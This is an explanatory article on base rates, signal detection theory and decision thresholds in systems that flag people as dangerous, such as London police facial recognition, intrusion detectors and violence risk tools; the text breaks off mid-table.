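# Base rates and decision thresholds in AI systems that flag people as dangerous

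## Scores, thresholds and the four possible outcomes

Many AI systems score people for danger. Police camera systems compare faces in the street with photographs of people the police are looking for. Classifiers, programs that sort their input into categories, rate chatbot conversations and online posts for signs of violence, and similar programs monitor AI agents and the accounts that run them. When a score passes a set value, the threshold, the system raises a flag, and somebody usually has to decide what to do about it. How likely a flag is to be correct depends on how rare dangerous people are among those screened, how well the score separates them from everyone else, and where the operator sets the threshold.

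On 23 February 2024 Shaun Thompson, a volunteer with a group that tries to keep young people out of violence, walked past a Metropolitan Police facial recognition camera near London Bridge station. The system matched his face to a photograph of his brother, and officers stopped him. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breach of bail, after an allegation that he had seriously injured Thompson. The High Court judges Holgate and Farbey (2026) recount in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* that the officers doubted they had the right man. They still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. They let him go after checking the brother's police record and seeing a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone.

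Software turns each photograph on the watchlist, the list of people sought in that deployment, into a set of numbers describing the face. It does the same for every face that comes close enough to the camera, then compares the two sets to produce a similarity score. If the score does not exceed a pre-set threshold, the system blurs the face on the officers' screens and immediately deletes the numbers describing it. If the score exceeds the threshold, the system alerts a trained officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. Under the force's current policy, an alert must not lead automatically to a stop and is not enough by itself to justify an arrest. The threshold was 0.6 when Thompson walked by. According to Holgate and Farbey, the police raised it to 0.62 in July 2024 and to 0.64 later that month.

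### Two overlapping distributions

Thompson's score was high because brothers can look alike. Any score based on imperfect evidence will sometimes be high for the wrong person. Signal detection theory is the standard account of such errors. In *Enhancing Aviation Security Through the Use of Signal Detection Theory*, Scurich, John and Burns trace the theory to radar work in the Second World War, when operators had to decide whether a blip on a noisy screen was an aircraft. Psychologists then applied it in psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive, and David Green and John Swets published the standard textbook in 1966. A listener who often reports a faint tone may have good hearing or may be quick to say yes, and the theory let experimenters measure the two separately.

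Swets later worked with the psychologist Robyn Dawes and the law professor John Monahan to apply the theory to judgments of dangerousness. Monahan had written an influential 1981 monograph on predicting violence, and the psychiatrist Douglas Mossman notes that the US Supreme Court called him the "leading thinker" on the subject. Swets, Dawes and Monahan's *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (2000) lists "Will this individual commit violence?" alongside questions about tumours, luggage and approaching aircraft, and treats them all as the same kind of problem.

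Their model places the evidence about each case on a single scale. In their example, the evidence is the pressure inside an eye, used to diagnose glaucoma. Healthy eyes give readings from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A doctor who wants to be consistent picks a threshold, say 30, and calls every eye above it diseased. Some healthy eyes will be above the threshold and wrongly called diseased, and some diseased eyes will be below it and missed.

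With people in place of eyes, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Score above the threshold | Score below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous person | Hit | Miss |
| Harmless person | False alarm | Correct pass |

The hit rate is the share of dangerous people whom the system flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless people whom it flags. The remaining dangerous people are misses and the remaining harmless people are correct passes, so these two rates fully describe the system's performance at a given threshold. Precision, the share of flags that are right, depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of screened people who are dangerous.

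Face matching has this overlap too. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested the software that the Metropolitan Police used, and no threshold would have sorted every case correctly. In some 4,000 searches with still photographs, the highest score between two different people was 0.653, excluding a pair of identical twins. In thirteen searches, the right person scored lower than that, typically because of shadows or reflections on glasses. The twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, the usual range for two pictures of one person.

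### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

The laboratory also tested the software on street video. About 400 volunteers walked repeatedly past police cameras in London and Cardiff in 2022, and the testers compared the recordings with a list of 178,000 police images, about twenty times longer than any list in operational use. A hit here means the software recognised a volunteer whose picture was on the list, and a false alarm means it matched a volunteer to somebody else. The last column is calculated from the two before it, using a formula explained below.

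| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 3.8 |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 3.8 |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 3.8 |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | 4.2 |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0% | no finite value |

Each higher setting produced fewer false alarms but also fewer hits. From the lowest setting to the highest, false alarms fell to zero and misses rose from 6% to 21%. The College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), part of the official guidance for police in England and Wales, warns that a force that concentrates on maximising hits may get more false alerts than it can manage. It suggests a false-alert rate of 0.1% or less in most situations.

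Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", measures how far apart the scores of dangerous and harmless people lie, in standard deviations, wherever the threshold is. The formula is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal, bell-shaped curve: z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) about −1. For the threshold of 0.60 in the table, z(85%) is 1.04 and z(0.25%) is −2.81, which gives 3.8. The formula assumes that both groups have normally distributed scores with equal spread, and real scores only approximate this. Even so, d′ hardly moves over the first three rows, though the false-alarm rate falls by more than three quarters. The 4.2 deserves little weight, since it rests on two false alarms by the same person.

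Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of breast cancers and wrongly suspects cancer in 20% of healthy women. With a more lenient threshold, these figures rise to 95% and 50%. Swets and colleagues ask their readers whether the radiologist has become better at the job. The same calculation gives a d′ of 1.68 before the change and 1.64 after it, so skill is practically unchanged. The radiologist now says yes more readily, catching 15 more cancers in every 100 but also alarming 30 more healthy women in every 100. This is a threshold shift, meaning a change in how readily a person or system flags cases without a change in how well they tell cases apart.

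A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between hits and false alarms. It plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, from the strictest, where both are near zero, to the most lenient, where both are near 100%. Changing the threshold moves the operator along the curve, but only better evidence raises the curve itself. The area under the curve measures its height, and is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. This area is also the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous person has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one.

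In the face-matching tests, better evidence reduced both kinds of error. An earlier version of the software recognised about 72% of the people it should have, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. For the newer version, the National Physical Laboratory reported 89% and, for a watchlist of 10,000, an expected false-alarm rate of 0.017%. The false-alarm rate fell even though the earlier trials had used shorter lists, which produce fewer false alarms. Evidence can also get worse. With the threshold fixed at 0.60, the hit rate was 91% when the street was quiet and 85% when it was crowded, partly because tall people blocked the view of short ones.

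A threshold's number has meaning only on its own scale. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers another company's software, run on the same recordings. That software also reached 89% hits and 0.017% false alarms, on a list of 18,000, at a threshold of 55. Who chooses the number varies too. Skeem and Monahan's *Current Directions in Violence Risk Assessment* (2011) describes Virginia's law on the commitment of sexually violent predators, which names the risk instrument that assessors must use and sets the score a person must reach before the process can continue. British police forces have no such legal standard for facial recognition, and Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* describes forces taking different approaches.

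### A million people, ten of them dangerous

In an invented example, a classifier screens a million people, ten of whom will seriously harm someone, so the base rate is 0.001%. The harmless people's scores are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The dangerous people's scores are also normally distributed, with a mean of 3 and the same standard deviation, so d′ is 3.

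With the threshold at 1.5, halfway between the two means, the classifier flags about 93% of dangerous people and 6.7% of harmless ones. With the threshold at 4, it flags about 16% of dangerous people and 0.003% of harmless ones. The formula gives a d′ of 3 in both cases (1.5 − (−1.5) and −1 − (−4)). A better classifier, with a d′ of 4 and its threshold again halfway between the means, would flag 97.7% of dangerous people and 2.3% of harmless ones. Moving the first classifier's threshold could not improve both rates at once.

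The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the person is dangerous than if not. For a score of x in this example, it is the height of the dangerous curve at x divided by the height of the harmless one, which equals e^(3x − 4.5). A score of exactly 1.5 is equally probable from either group, so its ratio is 1. A score of 4 has a ratio of about 1,800. Often the person who is sent a flag learns only that the score passed the threshold. The ratio is then the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate, which is about 14 at a threshold of 1.5 and about 5,000 at a threshold of 4. Calculating the probability that the flagged person is dangerous also requires the base rate, which Bayes' theorem combines with the likelihood ratio.

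A d′ of 3 is generous. Scurich and colleagues collected published values for tests in several fields and found that values of 3 or more were rare. The values were 0.8 for eyewitnesses identifying faces, 1.0 for tornado forecasts, 2.0 for a common prostate cancer test and between 1.5 and 2.7 for polygraphs. The face matcher in London reached about 3.8 on a very long list, but its task was to tell whether two pictures showed the same person.

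### What a flag asserts

That difference in task matters for every figure of this kind, because a flag can mean that a person is on a list, has said something violent, or will do harm.

The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022) defines a facial recognition alert as true when the face in the video and the image on the watchlist belong to the same person, regardless of what that person has done. The Metropolitan Police may put missing people and victims of serious crime on a watchlist as well as suspects, so a true alert does not necessarily identify someone dangerous. The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) describes an alert in Victoria, after which officers briefly questioned a man and let him go. Police later explained that the alert concerned court-imposed restrictions and that there was no arrest warrant, so the match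 may have been correct even though he was released.

A flag on a chat or post concerns what the person wrote, so it counts as correct if the text is violent, even when the writer is a novelist or is repeating a threat they received.

A prediction of harm is much harder to check, because the outcome is known only later, if ever. Developers therefore need a stand-in for "dangerous". For airline passengers, Scurich and colleagues suggest sorting people by whether the FBI holds reports of suspicious activity about them, though they concede that such data might be hard to find. A score tuned on those reports will be good at picking out people who attract reports, but we still won't know how many of those people are dangerous. In the invented population, "dangerous" means that the person will do harm, so a hit rate measured against a watchlist or a set of violent messages cannot simply replace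 the 93%.

The person who receives the flag also has a threshold, which is the amount of evidence they need before acting. Harman, Zhang and Greening (2019), in *Basic Processes in Dynamic Decision Making*, review experiments on the decision to shoot that use a model with such a threshold, in which a person gathers evidence from moment to moment and then makes a rapid choice. They note that gathering evidence slowly with a low threshold may lead to much the same decision as gathering it quickly with a high one. An observer who sees only the decision cannot tell which process produced it.

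Three more terms describe how well people use a machine's output. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the judgment is right. A well-calibrated officer is right four times in five when 80% sure. Machines that state probabilities can also be well or badly calibrated. Automation bias is following a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. Base-rate neglect is judging a flag by the test's accuracy while ignoring how rare the target is. It makes a good instrument easy to overrate. Mossman described it as a seeming paradox that even reasonably accurate assessments of violence "may not have much practical value" for the clinicians who use them.

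## Why most flags can be wrong when dangerous people are rare

At a threshold of 1.5, the invented classifier has a hit rate of 93% and a false-alarm rate of 6.7%. If only ten people in a population of one million are dangerous, it flags about 9 of them and about 67,000 harmless people. Its precision is therefore 0.014%, or about one correct flag in 7,200.

### From the base rate to precision

Let b be the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. Among N people, the system correctly flags N × b × H and wrongly flags N × (1 − b) × F. Dividing the correct flags by the wrong ones gives the odds that a flag is right:

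b/(1 − b) × H/F.

The fraction b/(1 − b) is the prior odds, meaning the odds that a person is dangerous before anyone looks at the score. H/F is the likelihood ratio of a flag. This is Bayes' theorem in its odds form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

Precision is the posterior odds divided by one plus the posterior odds. The number of people screened, N, cancels out, so screening ten million people instead of one million produces ten times as many false flags but the same precision.

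In the example, the prior odds that a person is dangerous are 1 to 99,999. The likelihood ratio of 14 at threshold 1.5 raises them to about 1 to 7,200, and the ratio of 5,000 at threshold 4 raises them to 1 to 20. The stricter threshold gives about 1.6 true flags and 32 false ones, a precision of 4.8%. An investigator could work through 34 names in a week, but the list would miss more than eight of the ten dangerous people.

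The same classifier looks very different when dangerous people are more common:

| Base rate | Precision at threshold 1.5 | Precision at threshold 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 0.014% | 4.8% |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | 1.4% | 83% |
| 1% | 12% | 98% |
| 10% | 61% | 99.8% |

At the lowest base rate, raising the threshold further eventually makes most flags correct. Precision reaches one half at a threshold of about 5.1, but the classifier then catches only 2% of dangerous people, so it would usually miss all ten. To keep the 93% hit rate with half its flags correct, the classifier would need a d′ of about 5.8.

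Further evidence can raise the odds that a flagged person is dangerous beyond what changing the threshold can achieve. The posterior odds after one piece of evidence become the prior odds for the next, so likelihood ratios multiply. If an investigator checks the 34 names and finds something about one of them that is 20 times more probable for a dangerous person than for a harmless one, the odds for that person rise from 1 in 20 to about even. This works only if the new evidence is independent of the old. An officer who compares the same two photographs that the software compared is partly counting the same evidence twice, because if the software confused two brothers who look alike, the officer may well confuse them too.

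Overall accuracy, the share of all cases a system classifies correctly, does not reveal this problem. A system that never flagged anybody in the invented population would be 99.999% accurate, even though it would miss every dangerous person.

### Intruders in computer networks

This problem appeared early in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) considers programs that search a computer system's activity records for signs of a break-in. It assumes a million records and two attacks a day, with each attack leaving traces in ten records, for a total of 20. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags one normal record in 1,000, it raises about 1,000 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms are right. For two thirds of the alarms to be right, it must flag no more than one normal record in 100,000. Catching every attack record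 does not help much, because the hit rate cannot exceed 100%, while the false-alarm rate can be a hundred or more times too high.

Two decades later, Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that researchers were still publishing detectors with false-alarm rates around one in 100, and occasionally one in 1,000. Erbacher calculated how many analysts such rates would require. A network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day handles about 120 million packets (the small units in which data travels) an hour. If 0.37% of packets set off a false alarm, analysts face about 440,000 false alarms an hour. Each analyst can examine about twelve an hour, so the network needs about 37,000 analysts on duty and, with four shifts, nearly 150,000 in total.

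The exact number means little, as Erbacher concedes, and counting by packet probably inflates it. One odd but harmless exchange contains many packets and could set off hundreds of alarms that an analyst would dismiss together. Erbacher accepts that counting by session is less of a problem, but objects that nobody has validated the common defence that analysts can skip most false alarms at a glance. The review cites a survey in which 37% of security executives at large companies reported more than 10,000 alerts a month, roughly 14 an hour, and 52% of those alerts were false. Security teams can evidently work with alerts that are wrong half the time, provided there are few enough of them.

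Erbacher's point about test data applies well beyond computer networks. Researchers often test detectors on collections with far more attacks than real traffic contains, and in one collection attacks made up 40% of the cases. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal cases would have a precision of 98.5% on that collection but only 0.2% on Axelsson's records. Its error rates are the same in both cases, so a buyer can learn almost nothing from a test's precision figure without knowing how the test's base rate compares with the real one.

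### Fifteen matches out of a thousand

Some systems count coincidences instead of computing a single score. They check each person against many attributes, such as places visited, payments made and numbers called, and flag anyone who matches enough of them. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) shows mathematically that requiring many matches can be a weaker safeguard than it seems.

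In Pollanen's example, a rule flags anyone who matches at least 15 of 1,000 attributes, and an innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching each one. The chance of matching 15 attributes named in advance is 0.005 to the fifteenth power, about 3 in 10^35. But any 15 will do, and there are about 7 × 10^32 ways to choose 15 attributes from 1,000. An innocent person matches five on average, and the number of matches roughly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. This gives a 0.0226% chance of at least 15 matches, so in a city of a million innocent people, the rule flags about 226.

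The calculation treats different people's matches as independent. Pollanen says that large gatherings might link them, which would make a false alert more likely than estimated. That seems wrong if each person's chance of a false alert is fixed, because the expected number of false alerts is the population multiplied by that chance, which is 226 however closely the matches are linked. Links make the alerts clump together, for example with none in most weeks and thousands after a football match. If anything, clumping lowers the chance that at least one innocent person is flagged.

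The assumption that one person's attributes are independent matters far more. Someone who often walks down one suspicious street probably walks down the next one too. Suppose the thousand attributes come in 200 blocks of five, and a person who matches one attribute in a block always matches the other four. The average is still five matches per person, but matching just three blocks by chance is enough to reach 15, so the rule flags about 8% of innocent people, or 80,000 in the city. Real attributes would fall somewhere between full independence and this example, so 226 false flags is closer to a best case than to a forecast.

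Adding data has a similar effect. If the operator doubles the attributes to 2,000 and leaves the threshold at 15, the average innocent person matches ten, and the number of false flags rises from 226 to about 83,000. Pollanen concludes that beyond a certain scale no adjustment of the threshold can prevent failure. In the original example, though, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 brings the expected number of false flags below one. The higher threshold could also miss dangerous people, depending on how many attributes they match. The model includes no dangerous people, and Pollanen treats their detection as a separate question, so precision can't be calculated from the 226 false flags alone.

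Pollanen also uses a strict standard, under which a system counts as unreliable once it is nearly certain to flag at least one innocent person. A system could fail that test even if almost all of its flags were correct.

### Two police forces, one threshold

London's police cameras are such a system. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and falsely flagged ten people. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the 2,077 alerts were true, a precision of 99.5%. The force's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs every deployment from January to mid-October, and its rows add up to about 4.6 million faces and 2,900 alerts, 17 of them false. Officers left a few dozen other alerts unconfirmed, but even if all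 of those were wrong, precision was about 98%.

The British Transport Police scanned more than 500,000 faces in a facial recognition trial at London railway stations from February to July 2026. Liang (2026), in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial*, reports one false match and no arrests resulting from the technology. Carter (2026), in *Fraser Sampson questions British Transport Police Facial Recognition In London trial*, adds that the false match was the only alert in 18 deployments.

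| | Faces scanned | True alerts | False alerts | False alerts per million faces | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, 2024–25 | over 3 million | 2,067 | 10 | about 3 | 99.5% |
| Metropolitan Police, January–October 2026 | about 4.6 million | about 2,860 | 17 | about 4 | 99.4% |
| British Transport Police, February–July 2026 | over 500,000 | 0 | 1 | about 2 | 0% |

Per face, the two forces' systems raised false alarms about equally often, yet one was almost always right and the other never was.

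One false alert is very little evidence about a rate. Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) reported the same single false alert in June, among 330,000 faces, which is a rate of three per million. By the end of July the rate had fallen to two per million only because more people had walked past. A true rate anywhere between one in 20 million faces and 11 in a million could plausibly produce exactly one false alert in half a million faces. The absence of true alerts is much stronger evidence, because at the Metropolitan Police's rate, half a million faces would have produced more than 300.

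*'Orwellian mass surveillance'* (Jaffer, 2026) quotes a statement in which the British Transport Police confirmed that no alert had led to a match and said they had set "a deliberately high threshold" to avoid misidentifying people. But their published answers about the trial give the threshold as 0.64, the same value the Metropolitan Police used throughout 2026, so a stricter threshold does not explain the gap.

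The watchlists differed. The Metropolitan Police's list held between about 15,000 and 19,000 people on each deployment in 2026, while the railway force listed only people of interest to itself and used only custody photographs that it held. The base rate for a face-matching camera is the share of passers-by who are on the list, so it depends on the list as much as on the crowd. During the trial, officers at the stations arrested four people whom other forces wanted, but the cameras could have flagged them only if they were also on the railway force's list. The cameras may also have missed listed people in the stations without anyone noticing.

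By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an alert is right equal the odds that a passer-by is on the list multiplied by the alert's likelihood ratio. If the Metropolitan Police's cameras recognise 79% of listed people, as they did in the National Physical Laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.64, and falsely flag three faces in a million, that ratio is about 250,000. The number of true alerts implies that about one passer-by in 1,200 was on the list, so the odds that an alert is right are about 200 to 1, which matches the record. With the same likelihood ratio, most alerts would be wrong if fewer than one passer-by in 250,000 was on the list, equivalent to two people in the whole railway trial.

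The Metropolitan Police's deployments vary in the same way. On 17 July 2026, its cameras scanned 28,555 faces in Brixton and raised 25 alerts, all true. On 6 August, they scanned 28,189 faces near Leicester Square, with the same threshold and a watchlist of nearly the same length, and raised one alert. The force's six-month trial of fixed cameras in Croydon was closer in size to the railway trial. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reported over 470,000 faces scanned and one false alert, as in the stations, but also more than 170 arrests.

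### Two false alert rates

Both sides in the argument over these cameras quote a "false alert rate", but they often mean different things by it. The Metropolitan Police's 0.0003% is false alerts divided by faces scanned. It is close to the false-alarm rate because almost nobody who walks past is on the list. Dividing the same ten false alerts by the total number of alerts gives 0.5%, which is one minus precision. South West Londoner uses this per-alert rate when it reports a fall from 87.5% in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025.

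The share of scanned faces that are falsely flagged can be far lower than the share of alerts that are false. In Cricklewood on 3 August 2026, the cameras scanned 3,500 faces and raised six alerts, one of them false. The false alert rate in the log is 0.028% because it is a share of all the faces scanned. For an officer looking at an alert, the relevant figure was the share of alerts that were false, which was one in six.

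Loose wording makes the problem worse. The British Transport Police tell the public that about "1 in 230,000 recognitions" is incorrect in the Metropolitan Police's experience. A reader would naturally take a recognition to be an alert, but about one alert in 200 was wrong in 2024–25. The 1 in 230,000 figure makes sense only as a rate per face scanned. Erbacher found the same confusion in computer security, where published papers define "false alarm rate" in at least four incompatible ways, and one review ranked detectors by comparing rates calculated with different formulas.

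People who design or buy a system can use the per-face rate to predict how many false alerts a crowd will produce, but not to decide whether to believe a particular alert. Neither rate measures how errors differ between groups, but the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that eight of the ten people falsely flagged in 2024–25 were black.

The 99.5% precision also measures only whether the system identified people correctly. The 2,067 true alerts in 2024–25 led to 962 arrests. In the 2026 log, officers took no action after more than a third of alerts. Some people are on the list because a court has imposed conditions on them, and officers stop them to check that they are complying. At the Notting Hill Carnival in 2025, the Metropolitan Police stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions, so even if all 30 matches were correct,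 only one stop in ten found a breach.

That is still a far higher rate than random stops would give, because courts and police officers had already picked out the people on the list, one case at a time. The camera isn't used to judge who is dangerous. A classifier meant to find dangerous people among strangers has no such list, so the prior odds are those of the general population.

### Where violence is common

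Forensic psychiatrists and prison staff also predict violence, but in groups with a much higher base rate. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour in 73 samples involving 24 827 people* (Seena Fazel, Jay Singh, Helen Doll and colleagues, 2012) pooled studies of the questionnaires and checklists that assessors use. Nearly a quarter of the people in those samples offended during an average follow-up of about four years.

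Assessors using the instruments designed to predict violence flagged about 92% of the people who later became violent and about 64% of those who did not. That corresponds to a likelihood ratio of only 1.4 and a d′ of about 1, which is far below that of the classifier in the invented population. In the median sample, 41% of the flags were still right, compared with 0.014% for the invented classifier at threshold 1.5. Almost all of that precision comes from the base rate. These figures imply that about a third of the people assessed became violent, so an assessor who flagged everybody would have been right about a third of the time. If the same instrument screened the invented million, a flag would raise the odds from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 70,000.

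The instruments did better at identifying people who would not be violent. About 91% of the people assessors rated low risk were not violent, but that figure needs the same caution because most people in the samples were never violent. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools alone to decide on detention, sentencing or release.

The base rate can change even when the people and the tool stay the same. In a later study, *Prediction of violent reoffending on release from prison*, Fazel, Zheng Chang, Thomas Fanshawe and colleagues (2016) built a risk calculator from Swedish records and tested it on prisoners whose data they had not used to build it. For violent reoffending within one year of release, the calculator had a hit rate of 76%, a false-alarm rate of 39% and a precision of 21%. Within two years, the figures were 67%, 30% and 37%. The d′ was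 a little under 1 for both periods, so the tool separated the groups about equally well. Precision rose mainly because more of the prisoners had reoffended, from about 12% after one year to about 21% after two.

A vendor can raise a violence-prediction tool's precision without improving the tool, by predicting over a longer period or counting milder acts as violence. Comparing two tools by precision is therefore fair only if both used the same definition of violence and the same follow-up period.

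### Why people overlook the base rate

This arithmetic is simple, but educated people regularly get it wrong. In *Interpretation by Physicians of Clinical Laboratory Results* (1978), Ward Casscells, Arno Schoenberger and Thomas Graboys asked 60 doctors and medical students at Harvard teaching hospitals about a disease that affects one person in 1,000 and a test that is positive in 5% of healthy people. They asked for the chance that someone who tests positive has the disease. If the test catches every case, there is about one true positive for every 50 false ones, so the answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer, while 27 gave the most common answer, 95%.

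That answer confuses the probability that a healthy person tests negative with the probability that someone with a given result is healthy or ill. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, had already found what looks like a more general habit of neglecting base rates. They gave participants short descriptions of people and asked how likely each person was to be an engineer. Some participants read that the descriptions came from a group of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others read that the numbers were reversed. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a given description was of an engineer should differ between the two conditions by a factor of more than five, but the average answers were 50% in the first and 55% in the second.

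Participants did know how to use the base rate. When asked about a person they knew nothing about, they correctly answered 30% or 70%. But when they read a description with no useful information, they answered about 50%. Kahneman and Tversky proposed that people judge probability by resemblance, asking how much the person resembles a typical engineer. The number of engineers in the group doesn't affect resemblance, so people leave it out of their judgment.

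Jonathan Koehler (1996), in *The Base Rate Fallacy Reconsidered*, reviewed the experiments and argued that people seldom ignore base rates completely. They give a base rate more weight when it seems to explain the event or when they have learned it from experience. This is a fair correction, but giving the base rate some weight helps little when the danger is rare. Someone who intuitively lowers an estimate from 93% to 50% has partly accounted for the base rate, but the estimate is still several thousand times too high.

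Changing how the numbers are presented helps more than urging people to reason better. In *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage (1995) gave students the same problems either as percentages or as natural frequencies, which are counts of people from a single population. The students reasoned correctly in 16% of the percentage problems and 46% of the frequency problems. In natural frequencies, the invented example has ten dangerous people in a population of a million. The system flags nine of them and 67,000 of the others.

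Researchers disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage argued that human minds evolved to learn from counts of events. Other psychologists think counts simply let readers see that the nine people are a small part of everyone flagged. Counts also make the calculation simpler, because they already include the base rate and the reader only has to divide nine by the total number of flags.

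Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Natural Frequencies on Bayesian Reasoning*, combined the results of 35 articles and found that presenting problems as counts rather than percentages raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, which means about three quarters of participants still got the answer wrong.

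## How the costs of false alarms and misses set the threshold

Whether a flag is worth raising depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on how often the flag is right. If airport staff open a thousand flagged bags and find one bomb, 99.9% of the flags were wrong, but few passengers would want the searches to stop. The same precision would be intolerable if every flag led to an arrest.

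### The rule that minimises expected cost

Suppose an operator thinks a person is dangerous with probability q. Let C_FA be the cost of flagging a harmless person and C_miss the cost of passing a dangerous one. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − q) × C_FA, because it is a mistake only if the person is harmless. Passing has an expected cost of q × C_miss. Flagging is therefore cheaper when

q > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

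If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the operator should flag anyone who is more likely dangerous than not. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance of danger is enough to flag someone.

Because posterior odds are prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the same rule also tells the operator how strong the evidence must be. With a base rate of b, the operator should flag when

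likelihood ratio > (1 − b)/b × C_FA/C_miss.

If dangerous people are ten times rarer, or false alarms are ten times as harmful, the evidence for flagging someone must be about ten times stronger.

Each cost compares the wrong decision with the right one for the same person. C_FA is the cost of a false alarm minus the cost of a correct pass, and C_miss is the cost of a miss minus the cost of a hit. Suppose serious harm counts as 20,000 units, a police visit costs one unit, and a visit prevents the harm half the time. A miss then costs 20,000 and a hit costs 10,001 on average (one for the visit plus half of 20,000), so C_miss is 9,999. If visits never prevented harm, C_miss would be −1 and the operator should flag nobody, however accurate the classifier. Scurich and John note in *Constraints on Restraints*, a study of psychiatric wards, that many legal analyses skip this subtraction and treat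 hits and correct passes as equally good.

### What the rule gives for the million people

In the invented population, the odds against a person being dangerous are 99,999 to 1. If the operator judges a miss 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the likelihood ratio must exceed 99,999/10,000, or about 10, to justify a flag. A score of x has a likelihood ratio of e^(3x − 4.5), so the threshold is (4.5 + ln 10)/3, or about 2.27. The classifier then flags 77% of dangerous people and 1.2% of harmless ones, and about one in 1,500 flagged people is dangerous.

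The table repeats the calculation for two other judgments of how bad a miss is.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Likelihood ratio needed | Threshold | Dangerous people flagged, of ten | Harmless people flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 3.80 | 2.1 | 72 | 1 in 35 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 2.27 | 7.7 | 11,700 | 1 in 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.73 | 9.9 | 232,000 | 1 in 23,500 |

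Every row uses the same classifier and population. Depending on the number in the first column, which nobody can measure, the operator flags anywhere from 74 people to nearly 250,000.

The cost ratio is different from the number of false alarms per hit. In the middle row, the cost ratio of 10,000 applies to people who score exactly 2.27, the threshold, and who each have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous. Across everyone flagged, the operator accepts about 1,500 false alarms for each dangerous person caught. This lower figure doesn't justify lowering the threshold, because each extra hit would bring more than 10,000 extra false alarms.

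If a false alarm costs one unit, the errors in the middle row cost about 35,000 units. A threshold of 1.5 would cost about 73,000, a threshold of 4 about 84,000, and flagging nobody 100,000. Scurich and colleagues found that a badly placed threshold adds more to the cost when the score is good. In their airport calculations, with equally costly errors and equally large groups, the lowest achievable cost per passenger was 0.40 for a d′ of 0.5 and 0.07 for a d′ of 3. Treating everyone alike cost 0.50 in both cases, which is 0.10 above the minimum for the weaker score and 0.43 above it for the better one.

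### A threshold for each action

On 20 October 2025, an AI camera system in Baltimore County, Maryland, mistook a bag of crisps in a 17-year-old student's pocket for a gun. Police officers drew their weapons, forced the student, Taki Allen, to his knees, and handcuffed and searched him, according to Lungo and Johnson in *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions*. If somebody had recognised the bag in the picture before the police set out, the false alarm would have taken a few seconds of that person's time.

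C_FA therefore depends on what happens after the flag, so an operator who can respond in several ways needs several thresholds. The rows of the table can also represent three responses to the same danger. Suppose a miss costs 10,000 units, and a false alarm costs 0.01 units if an analyst takes a second look, 1 unit if the police visit, and 100 units if armed officers arrive. The second look becomes worthwhile at a score of 0.73, where the chance of danger is one in a million. The police visit becomes worthwhile at 2.27, where the chance is one in 10,000, and sending armed officers at 3.80, where it is about one in 100.

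This keeps C_miss the same for all three responses, which is a simplification. A ban from a website is a minor loss to a harmless user, but it may also do little to stop a dangerous one from attacking a neighbour. The threshold for a ban could therefore be higher than the small cost of a false alarm suggests. Chatbot companies face this problem when they choose between banning a user and going to the police. Qian (2026), in *Removable Defects*, calls the threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant" and considers a system badly built if its operator cannot adjust the threshold when the stakes change.

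Courts have long demanded more evidence for more serious actions. For *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016), 124 American judges translated legal standards into percentages:

| Standard | What it permits, for example | Judges' average | Standard deviation |
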